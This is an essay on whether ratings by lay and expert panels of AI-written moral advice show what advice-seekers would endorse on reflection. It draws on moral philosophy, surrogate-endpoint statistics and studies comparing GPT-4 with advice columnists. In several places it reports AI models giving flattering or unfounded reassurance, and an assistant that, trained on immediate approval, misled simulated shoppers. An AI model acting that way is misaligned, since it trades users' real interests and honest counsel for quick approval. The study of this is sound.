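# Ethicist panels and lay raters as judges of AI moral advice

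## What third-party ratings of moral advice are meant to stand in for

Since 2023, researchers have been asking people to judge the quality of moral advice from large language models, often side by side with a human expert's. The raters are usually members of the public, students, ethicists or clergy, reading about somebody else's marriage or job. They have often rated the models' advice as highly as a newspaper ethicist's, and sometimes higher. These ratings are hard to interpret because the person who has the problem, and who will live with the decision, is seldom among the raters.

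In an early study of this sort from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, Terwiesch and Meincke (2023) took twenty letters from "The Ethicist", the *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions, and had GPT-4 answer them in Appiah's style. One letter came from a 44-year-old man who has never told his spouse of ten years about a trust fund that pays him $25,000 a month. He has never held a full-time job, but when they met he said he was a consultant, and the spouse, a doctor who works long hours, never questioned it. He has often assured the spouse, who loves the work, that his secure income makes it unnecessary. His family has always told him to keep quiet about the money, but he is finding the secret hard to bear and asks whether he should tell his spouse.

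GPT-4 advised the husband to tell his spouse, mainly because the secrecy had denied the spouse an informed choice, particularly about whether to work so hard. That concern is reasonable, but the husband says in his letter that he has offered reassurance on that point for years. Perhaps the spouse never believed it, coming from a man with a consultant's income. The husband would know, or could find out. GPT-4 also did not address the invented job, which may be the hardest part to confess, or the family's warnings. It ended by reassuring him that his spouse loves him for who he is, although the spouse has had a false idea of who he is for fifteen years.

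The husband, his spouse or a philosopher could each judge whether this was good advice. The husband has the best claim to know what the marriage can stand, the spouse is the one he has deceived, and a philosopher might see most clearly what he owes. Terwiesch and Meincke chose the husband's perspective. They reasoned that most dilemmas have no single best solution, so the thing to measure is how useful the advice seems to the person facing the dilemma. Ideally they would have asked each letter-writer, but readers write to the column anonymously. Instead, they recruited 100 people from an online survey platform, 90 Wharton MBA students and a panel of 18 academics and clergy, and asked them to imagine that the dilemma was their own. These raters scored the two sources of advice as about equally useful.

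The researchers' second reason for using strangers was that one letter-writer supplies only one rating per answer, which is too little for statistics, whereas the online group alone supplied about 26 for each letter. This reason would have held even if every writer had signed a name. But a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of what strangers think, and can't show whether the husband would disagree with them.

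From here on, the husband is the *advice-seeker*, and anyone who judges the advice without having the problem is a *third-party rater*. Third-party raters who are trained in ethics are *expert raters*, and the rest are *lay raters*. Their ratings are a *proxy*, a measure researchers use in place of one they cannot take directly.

### Reflective endorsement

Suppose the researchers had found the husband and he had rated GPT-4's answer six out of seven on the afternoon he read it. His rating would be better than a stranger's, but we would still want to know whether he would accept the answer after adequate information, time and thought, free of manipulation. That acceptance would be his *reflective endorsement*.

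Each part of the definition matters in his case. Adequate information might include the legal terms of the trust, the reasons for his family's caution, and some idea of how his spouse has taken other people's secrets. Time matters because he has carried this for fifteen years, so any answer that promises an end to it will bring relief, which could be mistaken for agreement for a week or two. Acceptance should not count if it depended on flattering him or keeping something from him. "Adequate" is vague, and probably has to be, because nobody has all the facts about a marriage and a standard no one could meet would be useless for judging real advice. He can also endorse the advice without being pleased with the outcome. If he tells his spouse and the conversation goes terribly, he may still think a year later that telling was right.

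Reflective endorsement is different from *moral correctness*, though the two often coincide and are easy to confuse. In another of the twenty letters, a woman knows that a friend mistreats her nannies, and is torn between confronting the friend and keeping both the friendship and the social circle that comes with it. Suppose an adviser tells her to stay out of it, and after months of thinking it over with all the facts, she is still glad of the advice. She has reflectively endorsed it, even though the nannies are no better off and many people would think she did wrong. Conversely, she might never endorse sound advice to speak up.

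*Approval*, in these studies, is a favourable rating or choice that someone makes soon after reading an answer. Nearly every experiment of this kind records approval, since doing so takes only a few minutes and a click. The trust-fund husband could easily approve of GPT-4's reply and later change his mind. On first reading, he finds praise for leaning towards honesty and a promise that love will carry the conversation. Two weeks later, trying to work out what to say, he may notice that the reply contained nothing about the consulting job, and that he had taken comfort from an assurance GPT-4 had no basis for giving. People may also approve of advice without following it. Terwiesch and Meincke acknowledge that they measured only perceived usefulness and do not know how far anyone would have followed the advice. They also acknowledge that one rater might take "useful" to mean practical and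 another compassionate.

*Persuasiveness* is an answer's power to change opinion, whichever side it argues. A third letter came from an Egyptian-American man who had begun to distrust his fiancé during a long wait for a visa. An answer that dwelt on stories of sham engagements might well persuade him to end the engagement. If he later saw that the stories had nothing to do with his fiancé, and that the answer had played on a fear he already had, he would have been persuaded without endorsing the answer. Someone can also endorse an answer without being persuaded by it. One letter-writer, raising three adopted grandchildren while his wife lives in an institution, wanted validation for starting a new relationship. If he had already made up his mind, an answer that agreed with him would not have changed his opinion, yet he might endorse it for the rest of his life. Persuasion is not suspect in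 itself, since people often come to endorse a view because someone argued them into it. The definition rules out manipulation, which is narrower than persuasion.

### Qualified judges in moral philosophy

The idea of settling a moral question by asking the right sort of judge is much older than language models. Philosophers have disagreed about who the right judge is, and their disagreement bears directly on the use of panels.

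John Rawls's "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" (1951) proposed testing moral principles against the verdicts of what he called competent moral judges. The personal requirements were modest. A judge needs normal intelligence, ordinary knowledge of the world, an open mind when weighing reasons, a willingness to allow for personal bias, and a sympathetic grasp of the interests in conflict. Rawls was stricter about the conditions of judging. The judge must be safe from the consequences of the verdict, stand to gain nothing by it, have looked carefully into the facts, and have given everyone concerned a fair chance to put their side. Rawls treated these verdicts as data that a good set of principles should be able to explain, but he did not hold that the judges' agreement made an act right.

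Roderick Firth came closer to holding that. In "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952), he analysed the claim that an act is right as a claim about how an ideal observer would react to it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, has no stake in the matter and no special attachments, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. No such person exists. Firth wanted to explain what moral words mean, and real judges come into his analysis only as approximations of the ideal observer, some closer than others.

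Peter Railton and Michael Smith propose a different judge, an improved version of the person whose life is in question. In two papers of 1986, "Facts and Values" and "Moral Realism", Railton argued that what is good for someone is what that person, fully informed and thinking clearly, would want their actual, less informed self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk will make things worse. If he knew this, he would want his actual self to want clear fluids. Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that a person has reason to do what a fully rational version of them would want done in their real circumstances, weaknesses included. What the improved self advises can differ from what the improved self would do. In a case Smith uses elsewhere, a squash player has just lost and is furious. A calmer version of him would cross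 the court and shake the winner's hand, but would advise the actual man to stay away, because he might hit someone.

A panel of strangers has much in common with Rawls's judges and Firth's observer, and little with Lonnie's better-informed self. Its members have no stake in the husband's decision, which Rawls and Firth count as a qualification. The Wharton experts came mostly from universities outside the United States so that they would be less likely to have read the column, which brings them slightly closer to a judge without prior attachments. The raters still fall well short of Rawls's conditions. None of them heard from the spouse, and the online participants who scored single answers spent a median of about twenty minutes on ten letters and a short survey, or roughly two minutes a letter.

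More time and more facts would bring such a panel nearer to Firth's observer, but not much nearer to an improved version of the husband, because a stranger who learns everything about his marriage still has a stranger's loyalties and idea of what a marriage is for. Averaging the panel's scores widens the gap between the panel and the improved husband. Terwiesch and Meincke saw a version of this problem when they noted that a mean score penalises controversial advice. They suggest that two answers scoring 1 and 7 might serve a person better than a single safe answer scoring 5, since the person can ignore the bad one. Their suggestion makes sense if the person's own verdict is the one that counts.

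Two arguments favor relying on strangers. The first draws on Smith's belief that fully rational people would agree on what to do in any given circumstances. If he was right, it matters less whose improved self one consults, and a very good panel would end up close to the husband's own adviser. But this is among the more disputed claims in Smith's book, and raters who spend two minutes on a letter are far from fully rational. The better argument is that strangers are impartial. The husband has an obvious interest in hearing that he may keep his secret, and he is badly placed to weigh his spouse's interest. Disinterested readers may well judge what he owes better than he would, now or later, but they are guessing at which answer he could stand by. A high panel rating could therefore be fair evidence that advice is morally sound but poor evidence that the advice-seeker would endorse it, and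 most of the twenty letters raise both questions.

Reflective endorsement is a standard similar to Railton's and Smith's, but it concerns the actual person with adequate information, while they imagine a perfected person with full information. This avoids Connie Rosati's 1995 objection to full-information accounts, that knowing everything might change someone so much that they would have no special authority over the original person's life. Researchers could also try to observe endorsement by going back and asking the person. The drawback is that a real person can be wrong even after long thought.

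### Personal questions and developers' guidelines

The matter is practical because many people now take personal problems to chatbots. Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* reports a poll of 2,000 British adults that the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, released in October 2026. In the poll, 21% of all adults and 42% of Generation Z adults said they use AI chatbots for personal guidance. Of those users, 54% found the chatbot more helpful than their family and friends, and another 30% found the two equally helpful. *Public opinion towards AI* (2025) reports that 18% of the 2,189 British adults Ipsos surveyed online in July 2025 said they had ever used AI for advice about personal problems, though the two polls' questions differ too much for these figures to show a trend. The helpfulness figures come from the advice-seekers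 themselves, but they are general impressions, and the pollsters did not ask whether anyone still agreed with a particular piece of advice.

Two leading developers already appeal to reflection in their published guidelines. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says that acceptable forms of reliance on the model are those "that a person would endorse on reflection". The phrase is about dependence rather than the content of moral advice, but the same passage warns against serving people's short-term interest at long-term cost. OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes guidance that the model should consider how a user might respond to further information or a chance to think, as with an angry email that the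 user might regret sending. The model may raise such considerations, but it should not treat its forecast of the user's eventual view as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI concedes that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

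## When approval is evidence of endorsement, and how much

Strangers' approval might be a rough but useful guide to what an advice-seeker would endorse on reflection. Doctors use blood pressure in a similar way to judge the risk of stroke, although many people with high readings never have one. How rough a guide approval is depends on why raters score one answer higher than another.

### The parts of a rating

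One way to set this out is to write each rating as a sum:

rating = endorsability + style + match + persuasive force + noise

*Endorsability* is how far the advice-seeker would accept the answer on reflection. *Style* includes length, fluency and tone. *Match* is how far the answer agrees with the rater's *prior verdict*, or what the rater already thought about the case. *Persuasive force* is the effect of the answer's persuasiveness on the rater. *Noise* is how much the rating would change if the same person rated the same answer on another day.

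GPT-4's reply to the trust-fund husband might get a 6 because telling his spouse is something he could stand by, because the prose flows well, or because most raters already thought secrets were bad for a marriage. The score is the same in each case, and it is evidence of endorsement only to the extent that the first reason produced it.

Comparisons between two advisers have the same weakness. The Wharton raters scored GPT-4 and Appiah about equally, but one adviser could have been ahead on endorsability and behind by the same amount on something else. Terwiesch and Meincke had GPT-4 copy the length and layout of Appiah's replies, which should have narrowed any gap in style. They concede that GPT-4's high ratings might come from training that rewards agreeable answers, which copying the layout does not correct for.

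The sum is a simplification because its parts overlap. Clear writing can help someone think, and a good argument persuades partly because it is good. Among human advisers, style may even be a fair clue to endorsability, since people who have thought carefully about a problem often write carefully about it. But a language model can write polished prose about a problem it has handled badly, so a rater swayed by good prose could judge human advisers fairly well and still judge models poorly.

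### What one approval is worth

To put numbers on this, suppose that a rater either approves of an answer or doesn't, and that the advice-seeker either would endorse it on reflection or wouldn't. Suppose too that advice-seekers would endorse 60% of the answers in some collection, and that a typical rater approves 80% of those and 60% of the rest. (These figures are invented.)

Out of 1,000 answers, 600 are endorsable, and the rater approves 480 of them. The rater also approves 240 of the other 400. So 480 of the 720 approved answers, or about 67%, are endorsable. An answer picked at random has a 60% chance of being endorsable, so approval raises that chance by only about seven percentage points.

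The ratio of the two approval rates, 80 to 60 or 1.33, is the *likelihood ratio*. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the new odds as the starting odds multiplied by this ratio. A 60% chance is odds of 3 to 2, and multiplying by 1.33 gives 2 to 1, which is the same 67%. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged.

The next table keeps the 60% starting point and the 80% approval rate for endorsable answers, and varies how often raters approve of the other answers.

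| Approval rate for unendorsable answers | Likelihood ratio of an approval | Chance of endorsement after approval | Chance of endorsement after disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.89 | 57% | 75% |
| 80% | 1.00 | 60% | 60% |
| 60% | 1.33 | 67% | 43% |
| 30% | 2.67 | 80% | 30% |
| 10% | 8.00 | 92% | 25% |

Approval is strong evidence only when raters turn down most of the answers that advice-seekers would come to reject. Approving more of the endorsable answers hardly helps. Even if raters approved all of them, while still approving 60% of the others, approval would raise the chance that an answer is endorsable from 60% to only 71%. For approval to raise that chance to 95%, raters who approve 80% of endorsable answers could approve no more than about 6% of the rest. In the top row, approval lowers the chance that an answer is endorsable, which could happen if the worst advice were also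 the most flattering.

In the 60% row, disapproval lowers the probability from 60% to 43%, a much larger shift than approval produces. When raters like most of what they read, their disapproval is more informative than their approval. Researchers might also learn more from a seven-point scale by counting only 6s and 7s as approval, if unendorsable answers seldom score that high.

The chance that advice-seekers would endorse an approved answer also depends on the share of all answers they would endorse. If that share is only 20%, an approval from the 80/60 rater would raise the chance to just 25%.

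Totals suffer along with single approvals. In the example raters approve 72% of the collection, although advice-seekers would endorse 60%. Statisticians have lately worked on this problem for AI judges, the language models that developers use to grade other models' output, and their results hold for human judges too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the extreme case of a judge that approves everything and so reports 100% whatever the truth. For less extreme judges there is a correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen:

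true share = (overall approval rate − approval rate for unendorsable answers) ÷ (approval rate for endorsable answers − approval rate for unendorsable answers)

In this example, the correction is (72 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60), which recovers the 60%. But because the denominator is small, the corrected estimate would rise to 80% if sampling error pushed the overall approval rate up to 76%. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the variance of the correction grows with the inverse square of the denominator, which is a factor of 25 for a denominator of 0.2. The correction also requires both approval rates in the denominator, which nobody can learn from a panel alone.

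### Shared errors and the size of the panel

The natural response to a weak rater is to recruit more raters. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes.

Take a rater's error to be the part of the rating that endorsability does not explain. Some of it is peculiar to the rater, such as a bad mood or a misread sentence, and averaging over many raters removes it. Some of it affects everyone who reads the answer, such as the charm of a well-turned last paragraph, and averaging leaves it alone. If each rater's error has variance σ², and any two raters' errors have correlation r, the error in the mean of n ratings has variance

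σ² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

As n grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero and the first stays the same. With r = 0.2, the variance can never fall below a fifth of a single rater's, which is the variance five independent raters would give. n raters are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, which is at most 1/r. The Wharton online group gave each answer about 13 scores, equivalent to 3.8 independent ones if r was 0.2, and a thousand scores would have been equivalent to about 5.

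Using more letters reduces the effect of errors specific to one answer, because a lucky phrase in one reply and a clumsy one in another tend to cancel out. It does not reduce an error that affects every answer from the same source. If raters give every GPT-4 answer an extra half point for warmth, GPT-4's average will be half a point too high no matter how many raters and letters are used.

The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration, but researchers have measured the equivalent for AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers questions such as whether one sentence implies another, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the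 time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Using models from different developers barely helped. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten models with downloadable weights, which were worth 3.5 independent judges even when unanimous.

This weakens the evidence from a unanimous panel. If ten independent raters, each with the likelihood ratio of 1.33, all approved an answer, the chance of endorsement would rise from 60% to 96%. If the ten are equivalent to only 3.5 independent raters, it would rise to roughly 80%.

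Humans did better in Kohli's data. Ten annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies a correlation between their errors of about 0.08 to 0.16. However, Kohli treated the human majority's answer as correct, so mistakes that most annotators made were not counted, and the true correlation could be much higher. Panels on moral advice have the same problem. If the raters agree closely, they may all have seen what the advice-seeker would endorse, or they may all have been misled by the same closing paragraph, and we cannot tell which from their scores.

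The classic argument for large panels is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter on a yes-or-no question is more likely than not to be right, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another, then the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 as the group grows.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that votes can fail to be independent even when voters do not influence each other, because something else may have influenced several of them at once. Raters of moral advice usually work alone, but they have all read the same answer and the same letter, which gives the husband's account of the marriage but not his spouse's. The entry also describes a more realistic theorem that allows for common causes. Under that theorem, the circumstances that voters share limit the accuracy of even a huge group,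 so adding raters will not correct for a misleading letter.

Even if the raters in the 80/60 example are fully independent, they fail Condorcet's other condition, competence, on the unendorsable answers. They judge 64% of all answers correctly, but they approve 60% of the unendorsable ones, so they are right about those only 40% of the time, and a bigger panel makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A majority of 101 independent raters would approve practically every endorsable answer and about 98% of the others, so majority approval would be almost no evidence that an answer is endorsable. The percentage who approve would be far more informative, since it would be close to 80% for endorsable answers and close to 60% for the others. Studies should therefore report that percentage as well as the majority verdict. With errors correlated at 0.2, though, the percentages would vary by around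 20 points from answer to answer, and the two groups would overlap heavily.

Jury theorems also assume there is a fact for the voters to be right about, and philosophers dispute whether moral questions have one. That is less of a worry here because the question is whether the husband would endorse an answer after enough time and thought, and there can be a fact about that even if there are no moral facts.

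### What an average leaves out

Endorsability depends on both the answer and the person judging it. One of the Wharton letters came from someone who had broken off contact with an unpleasant father and wondered what they would owe him when he died. Suppose one answer is a blunt "nothing", which readers who have broken with a parent rate 7 and everyone else rates 1. If one reader in five has broken with a parent, that answer averages 2.2. A milder answer suggests marking the death privately, and everyone rates it 5. It wins easily, even though the letter-writer would rate the blunt answer higher. The blunt answer would win only if more than two-thirds of the panel rated it 7.

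Some disagreement of this kind is information about which sort of person an answer suits, but in the rating formula it would all look like noise. Averaging is the right way to treat noise, but it would lose this information. Terwiesch and Meincke raise the idea of offering one answer rated 1 and another rated 7 instead of a safe 5, which would help someone who can tell which answer is bad. But the man who wanted validation for a new relationship while his wife was in an institution might choose whichever answer gave it to him, which would be another case of immediate approval.

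Among the Wharton raters, the online group's scores had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. A panel split evenly between 1s and 7s would have a standard deviation of 3, so the typical answer cannot have divided readers that sharply. But the figure pools all twenty letters, so one or two very divisive answers could easily go unnoticed. Reporting the spread for each answer would reveal them, and it would be even better to find out which raters had been through something similar and look at their scores separately.

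### Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials

Medical researchers have long had to decide when a quick measurement can serve as a *surrogate endpoint*, a stand-in for a slower one. In multiple sclerosis, patients care about lasting disability, but relapses are quicker to count. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* examined whether relapses in the first year could stand in for worsening disability over two years.

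The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed the standard definition in 1989. A surrogate, in a phrase that *Informed decision‐making* quotes, should "yield unambiguous information about differential treatment effects on the true endpoint". Researchers usually turn this into four conditions:

1. The treatment affects the true outcome.
2. The treatment affects the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the true outcome are correlated.
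4. Once the analysis adjusts for the surrogate, the treatment makes no further difference to the true outcome.

For moral advice, the "treatment" is getting an answer from GPT-4 instead of Appiah, the surrogate is the panel's approval, and the true outcome is reflective endorsement. The fourth condition requires that advice-seekers be equally likely to endorse two answers with the same panel score, whoever wrote them. This is much harder to satisfy than the third condition. Approval could correlate well with endorsement among Appiah's answers and among GPT-4's, yet advice-seekers could be less likely to endorse a GPT-4 answer that scored 5.5 than an Appiah answer with the same score.

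In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which approval failed in this way. They trained two versions of a small language model as shopping assistants, the first on ratings that simulated customers gave right after the conversation and the second on ratings given after a simulated outcome. Then 200 people played customers who needed a product with a particular feature. Right after deciding whether to buy, they rated the two assistants almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once the buyers learned whether the product had the feature, the first assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first assistant and 23% for the second. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with how well the purchase met the customer's needs for the second assistant but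 not for the first.

Shopping is an easier case than moral advice because a television either has the resolution the customer asked for or doesn't. The participants were also only playing a part. Nobody can tell the trust-fund husband, a minute after he reads his answer, whether it was good. Still, the experiment clearly shows that two advisers can earn the same approval even when one deserves it much more than the other. The assistant that did badly had learned from immediate approval, which is also commonly used to train commercial chatbots.

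*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the main requirement among Prentice's conditions "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard", and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for people planning trials, considers the criteria important in concept but of limited practical use. The conditions would also be awkward to apply to moral advice. The first rules out testing approval on two advisers whose answers are equally endorsable, and a small study can easily pass the fourth by accident, because it may miss a real difference.

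A later approach tests whether, across many trials, treatments that do better on the surrogate also do better on the true outcome. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies it to companies that test changes to AI products on a quick automatic score before releasing them. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, proves that a measure can have this property without Prentice's, or Prentice's without this one. Agreement between judges and people on individual answers does not establish this cross-trial property either. In 183 past experiments from the news site Upworthy, the quick score predicted the real outcome so weakly that Schultzberg's rule would have required the full test every time. For moral advice, the equivalent evidence would be a long series of models or prompts, with both approval and endorsement measured for each. The comparison between GPT-4 and Appiah is only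 one point in such a series.

Schultzberg also shows how approval ratings can favor the worse adviser. Suppose that advice-seekers would endorse 60% of a columnist's answers and 50% of a model's. If raters approve 80% of the endorsable answers and 60% of the rest, the columnist gets 72% approval and the model 70%. The columnist still leads, but by two points instead of ten. Now suppose that the model's polish raises approval of its unendorsable answers from 60% to 70%. Its overall approval rises to 75%, putting it ahead of the columnist. Unequal error rates can therefore reverse a difference that equal ones would only shrink, and a larger panel would make the wrong result more precise without correcting it.

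### Correcting a panel with a few direct answers

If researchers can go back to some of the advice-seekers, they can use the panel's verdicts without fully trusting them. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to combine many easily obtained but possibly biased predictions with a few trustworthy measurements. The paper focuses on machine-learning predictions of things like protein structures, but a panel's verdicts can serve as the predictions just as well.

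Suppose that panels approve 80% of 1,000 answers. Researchers follow up a random 100 of the people who received them, after enough time for reflection. The panels had approved 82% of these 100 answers, and the advice-seekers endorse 66%. In this subset, then, the panels were 16 points too generous. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this measured error the *rectifier*, and subtract it from the overall figure:

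80% − (82% − 66%) = 64%

The follow-ups alone would have given 66%. The corrected figure is slightly lower because the 100 answers happened to be a little more popular with the panels than the full 1,000. The panels' bias does not skew the corrected figure, since the follow-ups measure it. Nearly all of the drop from 80% comes from those 100 people. The thousand panel verdicts can at best make the estimate more precise.

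How much the panel verdicts improve the estimate's precision depends on how often the panel and the advice-seeker agree about the same answer, which can't be determined from the percentages. In the best case, the panels approved all 66 of the endorsed answers and 16 of the others. The 95% confidence interval is then about 7.5 points either side of the estimate, compared with 9.3 points for the follow-ups alone. But suppose the panels approved 58 of the 66 endorsed answers and 24 of the other 34. The total is still 82 and the estimate is still 64%, but these panels discriminate about as poorly as the raters in the Bayesian example. The interval widens to about 11 points either side, so adding a thousand panel verdicts makes the estimate less precise than using the follow-ups alone.

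*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a refinement that prevents this. The researcher multiplies the panel's verdicts by a weight before using them, and a well-chosen weight guarantees a result at least as precise as the direct answers alone would give. For the panels in the second case, the best weight is about a quarter, and the interval comes to 9.1 points. The thousand verdicts then add about as much precision as following up four more people would.

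The method also requires the follow-ups to be a fair sample of everyone who got advice, but people choose whether to reply. Someone whose marriage ended after a confession may not want to fill in a questionnaire about it. If things went well for most of those who reply, the rectifier will be too small. The follow-up must also measure the right thing, because asking people an hour later would only use the advice-seeker's approval to correct strangers' approval.

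Researchers comparing a model with a columnist need separate follow-ups for each. If they pooled the follow-ups and subtracted 16 points from both approval scores, the gap in approval would stay the same, along with any bias in it. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, recommend checking the correction on a small sample from every new system. In their test, with GPT-5 supplying the trusted scores, a correction fitted to one model also worked for several others but failed for one that was instructed to be unhelpful.

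These checks have to continue after a panel has proved reliable. Schultzberg points out that a team that acts on the quick measure alone stops collecting the outcomes that would reveal a change in the measure's accuracy. The proposed remedy is to keep measuring the real outcome for a random share of decisions. For moral advice, that would mean following up with a few randomly chosen advice-seekers, including some who received answers the panel disliked.

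## How lay readers rate AI moral advice

In the experiments that gave AI moral advice its good reputation, researchers showed people a moral text by a model and another by a human, usually without saying which was which. They asked for an opinion immediately and did not follow up later. Lay raters mostly judged the model's text to be as good as the human's or slightly better. Yet when researchers asked people who they would want to answer a moral problem, most chose a human.

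### The comparative Moral Turing Test

The idea behind these experiments dates from 2000, when Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser considered a version of the Turing test limited to conversations about morality. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if a judge who questions it and a person cannot tell which is which. Limiting the conversation to morality would avoid arguments about ethical standards, since the judge only has to identify the machine. But it would reward skill at conversation, so they also considered a version based on conduct. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) quotes their description of this second version, in which the judge reads pairs of accounts of what a human and a machine did, with anything that identifies either removed.

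A machine could fail this version by behaving better than people do, because its good conduct would reveal that it is a machine. Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore proposed the *comparative Moral Turing Test*, in which the judge says whether one of the two is less moral than the other. The machine passes unless judges pick it as the less moral one.

The later experiments evaluated texts instead of actions. That change would matter a lot for a robot, since a machine can write well about honesty without being honest. It matters less for advice, which is already text and which someone else has to act on. A bigger difficulty is that the standard for passing depends on which human the machine has to match. A machine can also pass because the experiment was too small to detect that it was worse.

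### GPT-4 against undergraduates

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, knew of no earlier systematic attempt to run the test. They started with ten short descriptions of bad behaviour, five involving harm, such as a man robbing a passer-by at gunpoint for drug money, and five that only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. In an introductory philosophy course, 68 undergraduates explained in a few sentences why each act was or was not wrong, and two trained raters picked the best explanations. GPT-4 answered the same question in at most 600 characters, and the researchers kept its first attempt each time, so only the students' answers were selected for quality.

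A sample of Americans, chosen to match the adult population in age, gender and ethnicity, then read the ten pairs, and 286 remained after exclusions. They gave *blind ratings*, meaning they did not know whether a person or a model wrote each text. When the researchers asked afterwards who might have written the texts, only seven people suspected a machine. For each pair, raters said which text or author was more intelligent, more trustworthy and so on, or that they had no preference. A choice for GPT-4 counted as −1 and a choice for the student as +1, so each rater's score on each quality could range from −10 to +10.

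| Quality | Mean score (negative favours GPT-4) |
|---|---|
| Intelligent | −2.96 |
| Rational | −2.40 |
| Rater agrees with it | −2.10 |
| Trustworthy | −1.54 |
| Virtuous | −1.17 |
| Fair | −1.12 |
| Author is a better person | −1.08 |
| Unemotional | −0.34 |
| Unbiased | −0.21 |
| Compassionate | 0.01 |

The last three differences were not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running ten tests. The median rater's average score across all ten qualities was −1.40, a large effect (r = −0.64).

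A score of 1.4 out of a possible 10 counts as a large effect here because r, the test statistic divided by the square root of the number of raters, reflects how consistently people leaned towards GPT-4 more than how far they leaned. Most people leaned only slightly. Even on intelligence, where GPT-4's lead was widest, the average score is equivalent to choosing GPT-4 six times, the student three times and neither once.

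The researchers then told raters that a chatbot had written one text in each pair and asked them to identify it. The median rater got seven out of ten right. So GPT-4 passed the comparative test and failed the ordinary one, a combination Allen, Varner and Zinser had allowed for. It isn't clear that raters recognized GPT-4 by its superior morals, though, since they most often mentioned word choice and length.

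These texts justify verdicts rather than give advice. The gunman isn't deciding whether to rob someone, and presumably almost every rater thought he was wrong before reading any explanation. The experiment is decent evidence that people admire how GPT-4 justifies a verdict, but since nobody in it is seeking advice, it can't show whether an advice-seeker would endorse the verdict.

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) first asked 501 US adults to rate moral explanations by GPT-3.5 and by other participants. Raters found GPT-3.5's explanations more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful, and agreed with them more often. The differences were small, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

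### GPT-4 against newspaper columnists

Newspaper advice columnists are harder to beat than undergraduates, and they answer people who write in about their own problems. *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's answers with columnists' answers to five questions from each of ten columns, including Dear Abby, Miss Manners and The Ethicist. The researchers gave GPT-4 each question with no instructions about style and kept its first answer. Then 404 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, each read one question with both answers and said which answer was more balanced, more complete, more empathetic, more helpful and better overall.

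Raters scored ChatGPT's answers above the columnists' on all five counts, by margins very unlikely to be due to chance. ChatGPT's answers again scored higher in a second survey of 401 people, in which the researchers kept them to the length of the columnists' answers. Raters could not tell which answer came from the computer; 54% guessed correctly in the first survey and 49% in the second. But 77% in the first survey and 85% in the second said they would want a human to answer a social dilemma of their own.

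Each question had only about eight readers, so the surveys are informative about advice columns in general but not about any single letter. The columnists were also writing for a newspaper, where a reply has to interest thousands of people who don't have the problem, and their replies averaged 142 words. In a private letter, Miss Manners might be more empathetic and would certainly be more complete. Holding ChatGPT to the same length does not remove the columnists' disadvantage, because ChatGPT was still writing only for the person who asked.

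In their second study, Dillion and colleagues had 900 people rate advice on 50 dilemmas from Appiah's column, The Ethicist. Appiah wrote some of the advice, and GPT-4o, a newer model than GPT-4, wrote the rest. Raters judged GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), which argues against using models in place of human participants, describes GPT-4o's lead as slight.

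Nuance scores did not differ significantly. People usually write to The Ethicist because they see reasons on both sides, and a reply that skips half the difficulty may still look correct to someone who doesn't have to live with the result. If so, nuance scores could be a better guide than correctness scores to what the letter-writers would endorse, but nobody asked them.

GPT-4o may also have had an advantage, because its training data could have included Appiah's published replies, letting it draw on his own work. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that the training data covers a period that overlaps with the dates of some of these letters. Howe and colleagues chose questions going back to 2019, so the same concern applies to the older ones.

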